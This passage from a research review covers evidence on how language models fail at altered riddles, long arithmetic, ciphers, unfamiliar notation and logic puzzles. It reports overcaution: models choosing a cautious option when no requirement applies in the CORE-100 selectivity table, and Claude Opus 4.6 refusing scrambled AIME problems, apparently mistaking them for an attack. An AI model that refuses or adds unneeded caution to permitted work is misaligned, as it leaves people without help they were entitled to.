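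| | Cautious option when required (p_A) | Cautious option when not required (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Human judges | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |

All ten models applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one, so testing them only on the trick questions would have overstated every model's performance. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, with 91.6% accuracy on the trick questions but a balanced score of 80.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best accuracy on the trick questions but came fourth in selectivity. It never missed a requirement, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the cautious option for both versions.

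Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human judges, and by a very small margin. The human score is also somewhat too high, because the same people's judgments determined which pairs were included.

The original car wash error also persisted. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. For every other kind of requirement, the ten models chose correctly at least 92% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires fitted, the models correctly chose to drive 46% of the time on average.

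BrainBench has no matched questions without the hidden requirement, so a correct answer could come from noticing the requirement or from a general preference for the cautious answer. Wu and colleagues' benchmark reduces this problem by requiring a sound explanation, so a bare refusal doesn't count as a success. But all its requests are impossible, so it can't measure how often a model would object to a reasonable one.

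Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. In a separate check, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade replies and told it about the hidden requirement even when the question no longer contained it. It marked 95 of 96 correct replies to those questions as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no errors in 480 cases.

### Objections to these experiments

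Some altered questions have more than one reasonable answer. One altered riddle asks what has keys and can open locks, and Fascendini and colleagues accept a locksmith, anyone who has keys, or a keychain. Even the altered cowboy riddle can still be answered with a horse named Sunday, which the cowboy could ride out of town on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues scored the replies with and without allowing these alternatives, and all nine models did worse on the altered riddles both times.

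In a more doubtful case from Phantom Recall, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen river is also plausible, but their graders accepted only answers that matched the expected one. They also wrote versions with a narrower question for 43 of the more open-ended variants, including this one.

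CORE-100 is the best protected against this objection. Li and colleagues dropped a question about replacing a watch battery, for example, because many jewelry stores offer that service. Models still made errors on the remaining pairs, so ambiguity can't explain all of them. But most made far fewer errors than models did on the altered riddles or RoR-Bench. The tasks and models also differ, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from better questions.

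A model may also notice a change and assume it is a mistake. Phantom Recall includes a puzzle in which three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction". If this is taken literally, the ants all go the same way and can't collide. In the original puzzle they choose between two directions, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. Many people would probably do the same, since a random pick requires more than one option.

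The better results in unfamiliar settings don't rule out the possibility that models treat the changes as typos. A model can only "correct" a puzzle to a famous version if one exists, so recall and typo correction would both cause more errors on the familiar text. Yan and colleagues tested the typo explanation more directly by telling models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. The average drop shrank from 52 points to 47. Some models benefited more, with o1 rising from 29.9% to 41.0% on the altered problems. Assumed typos therefore seem to explain a small part of the drop, unless many models ignored the instruction.

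The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by questioning the definition of "fair" when asked whether a game was fair. A model that stopped guessing what people meant would be worse at ordinary questions.

Another objection, which applies mainly to the riddle study, is that the models were tested without extended reasoning. The same models might do better if they checked the text before answering. Evidence from the other studies is mixed. In Phantom Recall, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But the two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

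Comparisons of the same model with and without extended reasoning show smaller effects. On RoR-Bench's altered problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with extended reasoning and 26.8% without it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without it. In Tang's test, extended thinking raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about three points each. Reasoning models also made errors on CORE-100, where Li and colleagues left each model's reasoning at its default setting. Time to reason did not reliably remove the problem for these models. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the leaders on SimpleBench in September 2026, so they don't measure the effect in the strongest current models.

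A final objection is that people also rely on familiar patterns. More than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question for Wunderlich chose to walk. In the riddle study, 57.6% of people's errors on real riddles came from taking the text too literally. People and models both applied a default approach where it didn't fit, but their defaults differed.

The comparison between people and models is also uneven. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people had no memorized solution to mislead them. The models, however, had evidently seen many of the riddles in training. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle for years might also answer "the horse is named Sunday" before noticing the word "Monday". A fair comparison would require giving people altered versions of riddles they know by heart.

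Yan and colleagues considered a related defense, that models fail because nothing signals that the question is a brain teaser, as often happens with people. They showed models five other altered problems with solutions before each question. With these examples, o1's score rose from 29.9% to 43.9%, still about half its score on the original problems.

If almost every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, a model that assumes there is one will usually be right. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this assumption may be rational, but point out that the model still hasn't checked whether the question needs a trick. The assumption fails when a question merely resembles a riddle.

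## Experiments that make the same calculation longer or less familiar

An altered puzzle needs a different solution from the famous one, but researchers can also keep the solution method and change something else about the problem. Column addition works the same way on 2-digit numbers as on 200-digit numbers. Decoding a simple cipher takes the same steps whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words. Arithmetic in base 9 follows the same rules as in base 10, except that a column carries at 9 instead of 10. Researchers can therefore vary the length of a problem, the likelihood of its answer or the familiarity of its notation, and check whether a model's accuracy changes.

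Changes in length are the hardest to interpret. Even a careful person would make more mistakes in a 100-digit sum than in a ten-digit one, because it takes more steps. Falling accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model skipped the procedure, so researchers also look at the kinds of mistakes it makes. Problems of the same length take the same amount of work whether their answers are likely or unlikely, so a difference in accuracy between the two is better evidence that something other than the procedure affects the result.

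### Sums of up to 100 digits

The most detailed study of addition errors is *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026). They gave each model 100 random addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They accepted a reply if any number in it was the correct sum. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

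Every model without tools became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs did far better, though it sometimes skipped the program or miscopied the result.

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places in either direction. A random wrong answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

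A close-carry error happens in a column whose total only just reaches 10 or only just falls short. In 347 + 252, the tens column adds up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 599. A model that carries by mistake might write 699. In 347 + 255, the 1 carried from the units column brings the tens column to 10, so the answer is 602. A model that misses the carry out of the tens column might write 502.

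The order in which a model writes digits helps explain these errors. People add from right to left, but a model that gives only the answer writes the leftmost digit first, before working through the columns that might produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that models look one column ahead to predict the carry. That is enough if the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, which never carries, or to 10 or more, which always does. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, so a model that looks only one column ahead can't determine whether there is one.

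Together, the two patterns account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while Gemini and GPT-5 more often misaligned the numbers. A close-carry error usually leaves most of the answer's digits correct, but a misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, occasionally running to thousands of digits.

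GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, especially for longer numbers. The reason may be that its software splits numbers into three-digit tokens from the left and puts any remaining digits into a shorter token at the end. For example, 123456789 becomes "123", "456" and "789", while 1234567890 has an extra token containing only "0". Adding 51-digit numbers by the column method takes slightly more work than adding 50-digit ones, but given this pattern, GPT-5 is more likely to get the longer sum right.

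Comparisons between models support this explanation. Misalignment errors also rose and fell in a cycle of three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in the same way. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to receive one digit per token, did not show this cycle. When Claude and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they were most often off by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models were usually off by one. But one-digit tokens do not solve the problem, because the models that use them tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

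### How small error rates add up

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close-carry errors. Suppose a sum has n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. The chance that it gets all of them right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In a sum of random numbers, about 19% of columns are close carries, so a 50-digit sum has about 9.5 of them. If a model gets 1% of close carries wrong (p = 0.01), its chance of avoiding this type of error in a 50-digit sum is 0.99^9.5 ≈ 0.91, so it would get about one sum in eleven wrong. For 100 digits, the chance falls to about 0.83.

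To test the idea, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of these carries a model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent and occur with probability p, the probability of exactly i successes before the first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results were often close to this prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry, so the errors were not completely independent.

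The formula works less well for predicting what happens as problems get longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on three repetitive tasks without tools: adding long numbers, replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, and multiplying strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. If each step had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. The data ruled out this pattern for all 19 combinations of model and task analyzed. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short problems and then dropped steeply, at lengths from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task.

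Hou and colleagues describe the drop with the formula

A(N) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1)),

where A is the share of problems of length N that the model gets entirely right, β₀ is its error rate per step on the shortest problems, and α is how much that rate grows with each added step. If α = 1, the rate stays constant. Suppose β₀ = 0.001. With a constant rate, accuracy would be 95% at length 50, 90% at length 100 and 82% at length 200. With α = 1.02, it would be 88%, 49% and almost zero. Other curves of a similar shape fit the data about as well, and the researchers don't know what causes the drop.

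The two studies are compatible. Bie and colleagues compared sums with the same number of close carries, which are roughly similar in length. A model's error rate can be steady within a sum and still be higher in longer sums. Misalignment, which the close-carry formula leaves out, also becomes a problem in long sums. Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, so the model had to write much more than one answer. Good results on short problems are a poor guide to how a model will do on problems several times as long.

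### Sums of up to 1,000 digits with time to reason

Newer models do much better when they can reason at length. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten language models on 220 problems on October 31, 2026, as a baseline for a small system for exact arithmetic. The problems, 20 at each length, were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The prompt asked for the exact integer but did not forbid written working. The leading models ran at high reasoning effort and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The table gives the number of correct answers for six of the ten models.

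| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products (of 120) | Total (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |

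The top three models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, and none at the lengths that caused so much trouble in Google's study. Under the close-carry formula, a model with p = 0.01 would avoid close-carry errors in about 56% of 300-digit sums and 15% of 1,000-digit sums. GPT-6.1 Sol got 90% of the 300-digit sums and 95% of the 1,000-digit sums entirely right, so its error rate per carry must be far lower.

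Much of this improvement probably comes from written working, which lets a model add the columns from right to left and record each carry before it answers. But the two studies also used different models and prompts, although Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that made the models significantly more accurate. They don't state how much hidden reasoning their models could do. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from longer reasoning and how much from better training.

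More reasoning doesn't help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 of the 220 problems without a chain of thought but only 3 when it used one. In all 217 failures with a chain of thought, it reached its token limit before finishing.

The errors of the best models are harder to notice than an unfinished reply. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete, well within the token limit and in the same form as correct ones. They differed from the true sum in as few as one digit and as many as 637. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in nine of its 13 failures and gave a wrong answer in the other four.

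These results come from a single attempt at each problem, so the difference between 217 and 216 is not meaningful. A perfect score on 60 sums is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The sample is large enough to show that the best models have become much more reliable at these lengths, but not that they never make mistakes.

### Multiplication

Multiplying long numbers takes many more intermediate results than adding them. By the school method, multiplying two 20-digit numbers requires 400 single-digit products, which must then be added. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven older or smaller models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek V3, got every product of two 15-digit numbers wrong. The models were told to work step by step, and answers within 0.5% of the correct one counted as right.

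Patil and colleagues also asked for sums of many small products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. All seven models, whatever their size, were perfect with up to 12 products and failed somewhere between 20 and 30. They conclude that the networks' design limits how many intermediate results a model can keep track of. Mohsenvand found that four models correctly multiplied all 20 pairs of 20-digit numbers, which counts against a fixed limit of that kind. Perhaps these newer models are better at writing down intermediate results, so they don't need to keep track of them all at once.

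Small models often get much shorter products wrong when they have no room to write out their working. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 problems, from one-digit multiplication up to three-digit by four-digit. The prompt was just the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which did slightly better than the larger Qwen3.5-2B (56.4%).

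The wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were usually close, with an average error of 1.1%. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, an error of this type would be 5,425 or 5,465. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a mistake in carrying.

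This suggests that Qwen3.5-2B works out some properties of an answer, such as its rough size and whether a digit is even, more reliably than the digit itself. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it does not hold for language models in general. Bolton and colleagues also tried to fit a statistical model in which errors cluster where a column is close to carrying. This model works well for addition, but for multiplication it did worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere.

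### Why the likelihood of an answer matters

A correct sum is correct whether or not anyone has written that number before. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would nevertheless do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. Their argument starts from the training task. A model learns to find a probable output y for an input x, and by Bayes' rule

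P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y).

For a coded message x and a possible decoding y, P(x | y) measures how well the decoding fits the message, and P(y) is how likely y is as a sentence in general. In a cipher with a known rule, only one sentence fits. P(x | y) is zero for every other sentence, so P(y) should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the rule, so it gives some wrong sentences a small P(x | y) instead of zero. A wrong sentence can then get a higher overall probability than the correct one if it is more common.

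In one example from McCoy and colleagues, the correct answer is the unlikely sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 ended it with "own", which differs from "owl" by only one letter in the coded message. Suppose the network's decoding favors "owl" by 50 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end that sentence. The combined odds are then 20 to 1 in favor of "own". If the decoding favored "owl" by a million to 1, the combined odds would be 1,000 to 1 in favor of "owl". The effect should therefore shrink as a model gets better at the task, without necessarily disappearing. The researchers don't claim that a network computes these quantities separately, only that its behavior should look as if it did.

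The researchers tested the prediction with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4, then one of the best models, decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a scrambled order. The replacement words had the same number of letters and tokens as the originals, so differences in length don't explain the gap. Ku and colleagues cite a result from the same line of work, GPT-4's trouble with counting 29 letters. Its counting accuracy was more closely related to how common a number was in web text than to how large it was.

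GPT-4 also did better on the more common versions of a task. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 letters are common in web text, and GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with those shifts. For every other shift, including 2, it decoded less than 3%. It was right 33% of the time when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. A person who knew the procedure would find the common and rare versions about equally hard.

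GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Reversing an order does not seem to be hard in itself, because GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often.

GPT-4's wrong answers also tended toward familiar text. When asked to decode a message written in a rare cipher, a shift of ten letters, it sometimes produced a well-known saying or the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The argument predicts such errors when a model can recover little of the message, because its answer then depends almost entirely on P(y), the prior probability of the output text.

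### Ciphers after written reasoning

These tests asked for an answer without any intermediate steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time and write down each step. Its accuracy, which had been near zero for most shifts, rose to an average of 32%. It still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 26% when the answer was a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw" to 70% when it was a common word such as "mariner".

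Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew toward the middle of the alphabet. It rose again for shifts near 25, which a model can decode by moving one or two letters forward instead of many letters back. The exception was 13, by far the most common shift in web text, which had unusually high accuracy even though it takes the most steps in either direction. The model was therefore partly carrying out the procedure, with more errors when it took more steps, and partly relying on familiarity. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave it the same task with numbers in place of letters, it was almost perfect, so it could do the necessary arithmetic.

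Reasoning models reduced these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the 2023 tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. It did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it combined the first letters of a list of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time. GPT-4 had scored 76% on first letters and 3% on second letters.

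But o1 was still better at producing likely answers. In the cipher test, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely, and for some rare tasks it wrote far more than for the common versions, even though it was just as accurate. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks returned on harder problems. Near-perfect scores on easier word lists had hidden this gap, but when every word began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

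The letter-replacement task used by Hou and colleagues offers some evidence about later models. It is a cipher with a shift of one, applied to random strings, so the correct answers are never familiar text. GPT-5 and the other models were nearly perfect on short strings, which means they don't need a likely answer to carry out the procedure. The experiment included no likely answers for comparison, so it can't show whether they would have kept the models accurate on longer strings.

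### Unfamiliar notation

Changing the notation of a problem can also make a familiar procedure look new. In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, because the units add up to 9, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and the next column then also adds up to 9. Someone who ignored the base would answer 89. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, as well as base 10. They separately asked which number comes next after a given number in each base, to check that the models had understood the instruction.

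GPT-4 was much less accurate in the unusual bases, even when it could reason step by step. Accuracy also fell on other tasks, such as running Python programs in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, or judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models still did better than chance on most of the changed tasks. They had learned methods that partly carried over but worked best under the usual conditions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols.

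More recent models also lose accuracy when researchers disguise a problem. Linguistics Olympiad questions ask contestants to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples, so a model may have an advantage if it has seen the language in training. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the spelling in such questions to make the languages hard to recognize while keeping the logic of the solution. The benchmark has 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts. The best reasoning models' scores fell from about 0.59 on the original problems to 0.48 on the rewritten ones.

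The drop of 0.11 suggests that some of the original score came from knowledge of the languages. But most of the score remained, so the models could often work out the rules from the examples. The new spellings may also have split words into less convenient tokens, which would make the problems harder in a way unrelated to reasoning or knowledge.

Rewriting a question to look less familiar can also add steps to the solution. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average performance drops of about 41% to 49% when questions keep the same logic but take a less direct form. In one example, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn replace the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a key gives the number for each planet. Two computer science students checked that the original and rewritten questions matched. But a solver has to translate the planets back into numbers before solving the original problem, so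 part of the drop may come from this extra step and not from the unfamiliar appearance.

Changing only the names in a problem can have much less effect. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a test in which models read the formal rules of a game and worked out its state after several moves. Replacing the names in the rules of 35 games lowered accuracy only mildly. Random strings of letters lowered it least, even less than neutral labels such as "term1", while dictionary words lowered it most, apparently because their usual meanings conflicted with their roles in the game. A model that can follow rules full of meaningless names does not depend on having seen that particular game before.

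## Experiments on logic puzzles and long chains of steps

A hundred-digit sum repeats one simple operation. Logic puzzles and planning problems can take just as many steps, but the solver also has to choose the steps and carry earlier results into later ones. Researchers have tried to find out whether a model fails on these problems because it has no method, makes an error partway through a method it has, or stops before the end.

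### Tasks drawn as graphs

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew each problem as a graph with arrows connecting each intermediate result to the values needed to calculate it. One task is to pick numbers from a list so that the total is as large as possible and no two are neighbors. For the list 3, 5, 4, 1, a solver can work from left to right and record the best total so far. The best total is 3 after one number and 5 after two, because the 3 and the 5 are neighbors and can't both be picked. After three numbers it is 3 + 4 = 7, which is more than 5. Adding the last number to the best total after two numbers gives only 5 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 7.

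Suppose a model fails to apply the rule at the second number and writes 3 + 5 = 8. It then correctly compares 8 with 7 and keeps 8, and correctly compares 8 with 8 + 1 and answers 9. Dziri and colleagues call the first mistake a local error and the wrong values that follow from it propagation errors. They call it a restoration error when a wrong calculation produces the right value.

"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on puzzles with clues about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-3 was then trained on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 house puzzles. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger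 ones. Training it on written intermediate steps didn't change this, and neither did much longer training on multiplication.

The researchers also used the graphs to check how often the pieces of a calculation had appeared in the training data. Those pieces were much more common for problems the model got right, which suggests that it was partly matching familiar fragments. This is a correlation, though, and problems made of common pieces may be easier in other ways. The written steps also did not always matter to the result. When a model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its solutions contained at least one error in the steps.

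Dziri and colleagues suggested that these models' network design might inherently limit them on such tasks. Later models exceeded the particular limits the team measured. In Mohsenvand's October 2026 test, four models correctly multiplied every pair of 20-digit numbers they were given.

### Recovering from a mistake

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that long tasks should fail. Let ε be the chance that a model goes wrong at a step when everything before it is right, and c the chance that it gets back to the right value after going wrong. If sₙ is the chance that its value is right after n steps, then

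sₙ = (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term is the chance of staying right, and the second is the chance of recovering from an error. Without recovery, errors compound as in the addition error model. With recovery, the chance of being right levels off at c/(c + ε). The table assumes an error rate of 1% per step.

| Chance of recovery per step | Right after 10 steps | Right after 100 steps | Right after 1,000 steps |
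|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 9% | 93% | 90% | 90% |

Dziri and colleagues reached a pessimistic conclusion because they considered only accidental recovery, which is rare in their tasks. A model that checks its work could recover much more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered after 23.0% of detected failures on a set of visual puzzles. It also reports that they recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate. These rates describe whole answers, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they show that an assumption of no recovery is too strong for reasoning models.

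### Alice's brothers and sisters

Language models can fail even on short logic problems. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

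The researchers made four versions that differed only in the numbers, none larger than 7, and asked each at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another, a difference too large for random variation to explain over that many runs. Over all four versions, GPT-4o averaged 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%, and most other models were below 40%.

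Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The swings in accuracy mostly disappeared, even though the total number of girls is also M + 1. The models could evidently read the numbers, add them and recognize that Alice is a girl, but they didn't reliably include her when counting her brother's sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognize that the versions share the same structure, but they don't establish why some numbers caused more failures than others.

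Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer would not fix this. On the versions where models did badly, the most common answer was wrong and often came with a confident explanation.

The Alice problem became public in May 2024. Later that year, Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly made new versions of problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, for GSM-Symbolic. Nezhurina and colleagues consider the GSM-Symbolic evidence inconclusive for strong models, because GPT-4o handled the new versions well.

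Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem, and was almost always right on all four versions. It then did poorly on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and a brother named Bob. To test whether training on the problem could cause this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the one with Bob. Training on leaked test questions is therefore a plausible explanation for Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't prove that Claude had trained on them.

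Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on less exposed versions of the problem, including one with male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 was right 58.8% of the time on the friends problem and o1-mini 52.9%. Another model, which its developer had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It had solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a math contest for strong high-school students, but was right only 0.3% of the time on the friends problem.

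Most of the larger open reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60% across the friends problem and two harder versions, while the largest ordinary models stayed well below 20%. Written reasoning therefore helped considerably, but the open reasoning models' accuracy still swung widely between versions of the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview had much smaller swings and averaged above 70%, though the researchers could not rule out that it had seen similar problems. The paper lists o3-mini in one place among the models with strong swings and in another among those with weak ones.

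### Sudoku with unusual rules

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules and appearance of puzzles as well as their size. In an ordinary Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 block must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. In some of the variants, the blocks have irregular shapes, letters replace the digits, or both main diagonals must also contain every symbol. The benchmark has 5,250 puzzles from ten games, some of which have no solution. The 21 models tested averaged about 64% accuracy on ordinary puzzles and 35% on the variants, according to Liang and colleagues' conference slides.

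Much of this drop came from making the puzzles harder. The researchers estimated the effect of each type of change with a regression on the open models' results. In Sudoku, a larger space of possible answers lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points, an unusual form by 23 and an added rule by 14. In Binario, where the solver fills a grid with zeros and ones, a larger space of possible answers lowered accuracy by 74 points. Models had at most 32,768 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong, so some of these failures may have happened because the model ran out of tokens.

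A variant of Minesweeper gives better evidence that an unfamiliar rule can cause errors. In the ordinary game, a number shows how many mines are in the neighboring squares, while in the variant it shows how many clusters of mines are next to the square. A conventional solving program made fewer decisions on the variant than on ordinary puzzles, but the language models scored about 30 points lower. The variant isn't easier in every respect, though, because a solver has to keep track of which mines belong to the same cluster.

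Liang and colleagues then took 50 wrong answers from each of four models and had three other models vote on the type of error. For gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate open model, 38% were factual errors, meaning assertions that did not follow from the puzzle. Another 28% came from trying to search through too many possibilities, and 18% from misreading the rules or using a method that didn't fit. Errors of this last type made up 36% of the total for Kimi K2, which had the largest drop in accuracy, according to the published chart, though the paper's text gives roughly half. They were more common on the variants than on ordinary puzzles, as one would expect if patterns learned from the familiar game were interfering.

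The puzzles with no solution show again that a correct answer can come from the wrong process. When gpt-oss-120b correctly called a puzzle unsolvable, it usually gave a valid reason. MiniMax-M1, the weakest model, more often gave none and seemed to call a puzzle unsolvable because it had failed to solve it.

The best models of 2026 handle problems that look unfamiliar better. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or running the text back and forth across a grid, and told the models how to undo each change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, which are open models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, possibly because it misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

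Even Gemini was sensitive to layout. On AIME 2024 it solved 99% of the problems when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns. Unscrambling the text takes extra work, so these drops do not measure unfamiliarity alone.

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles where the solver must keep track of a property of the whole grid, such as whether a path forms a closed loop. In early 2026, even the leading models solved fewer than a quarter of the hard ones.

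### The Tower of Hanoi and its critics

The best-known dispute over long puzzles concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked reasoning models to list every move in four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

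Their river-crossing puzzle is similar to the farmer's. Several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat that holds two people, the solution takes 11 crossings.

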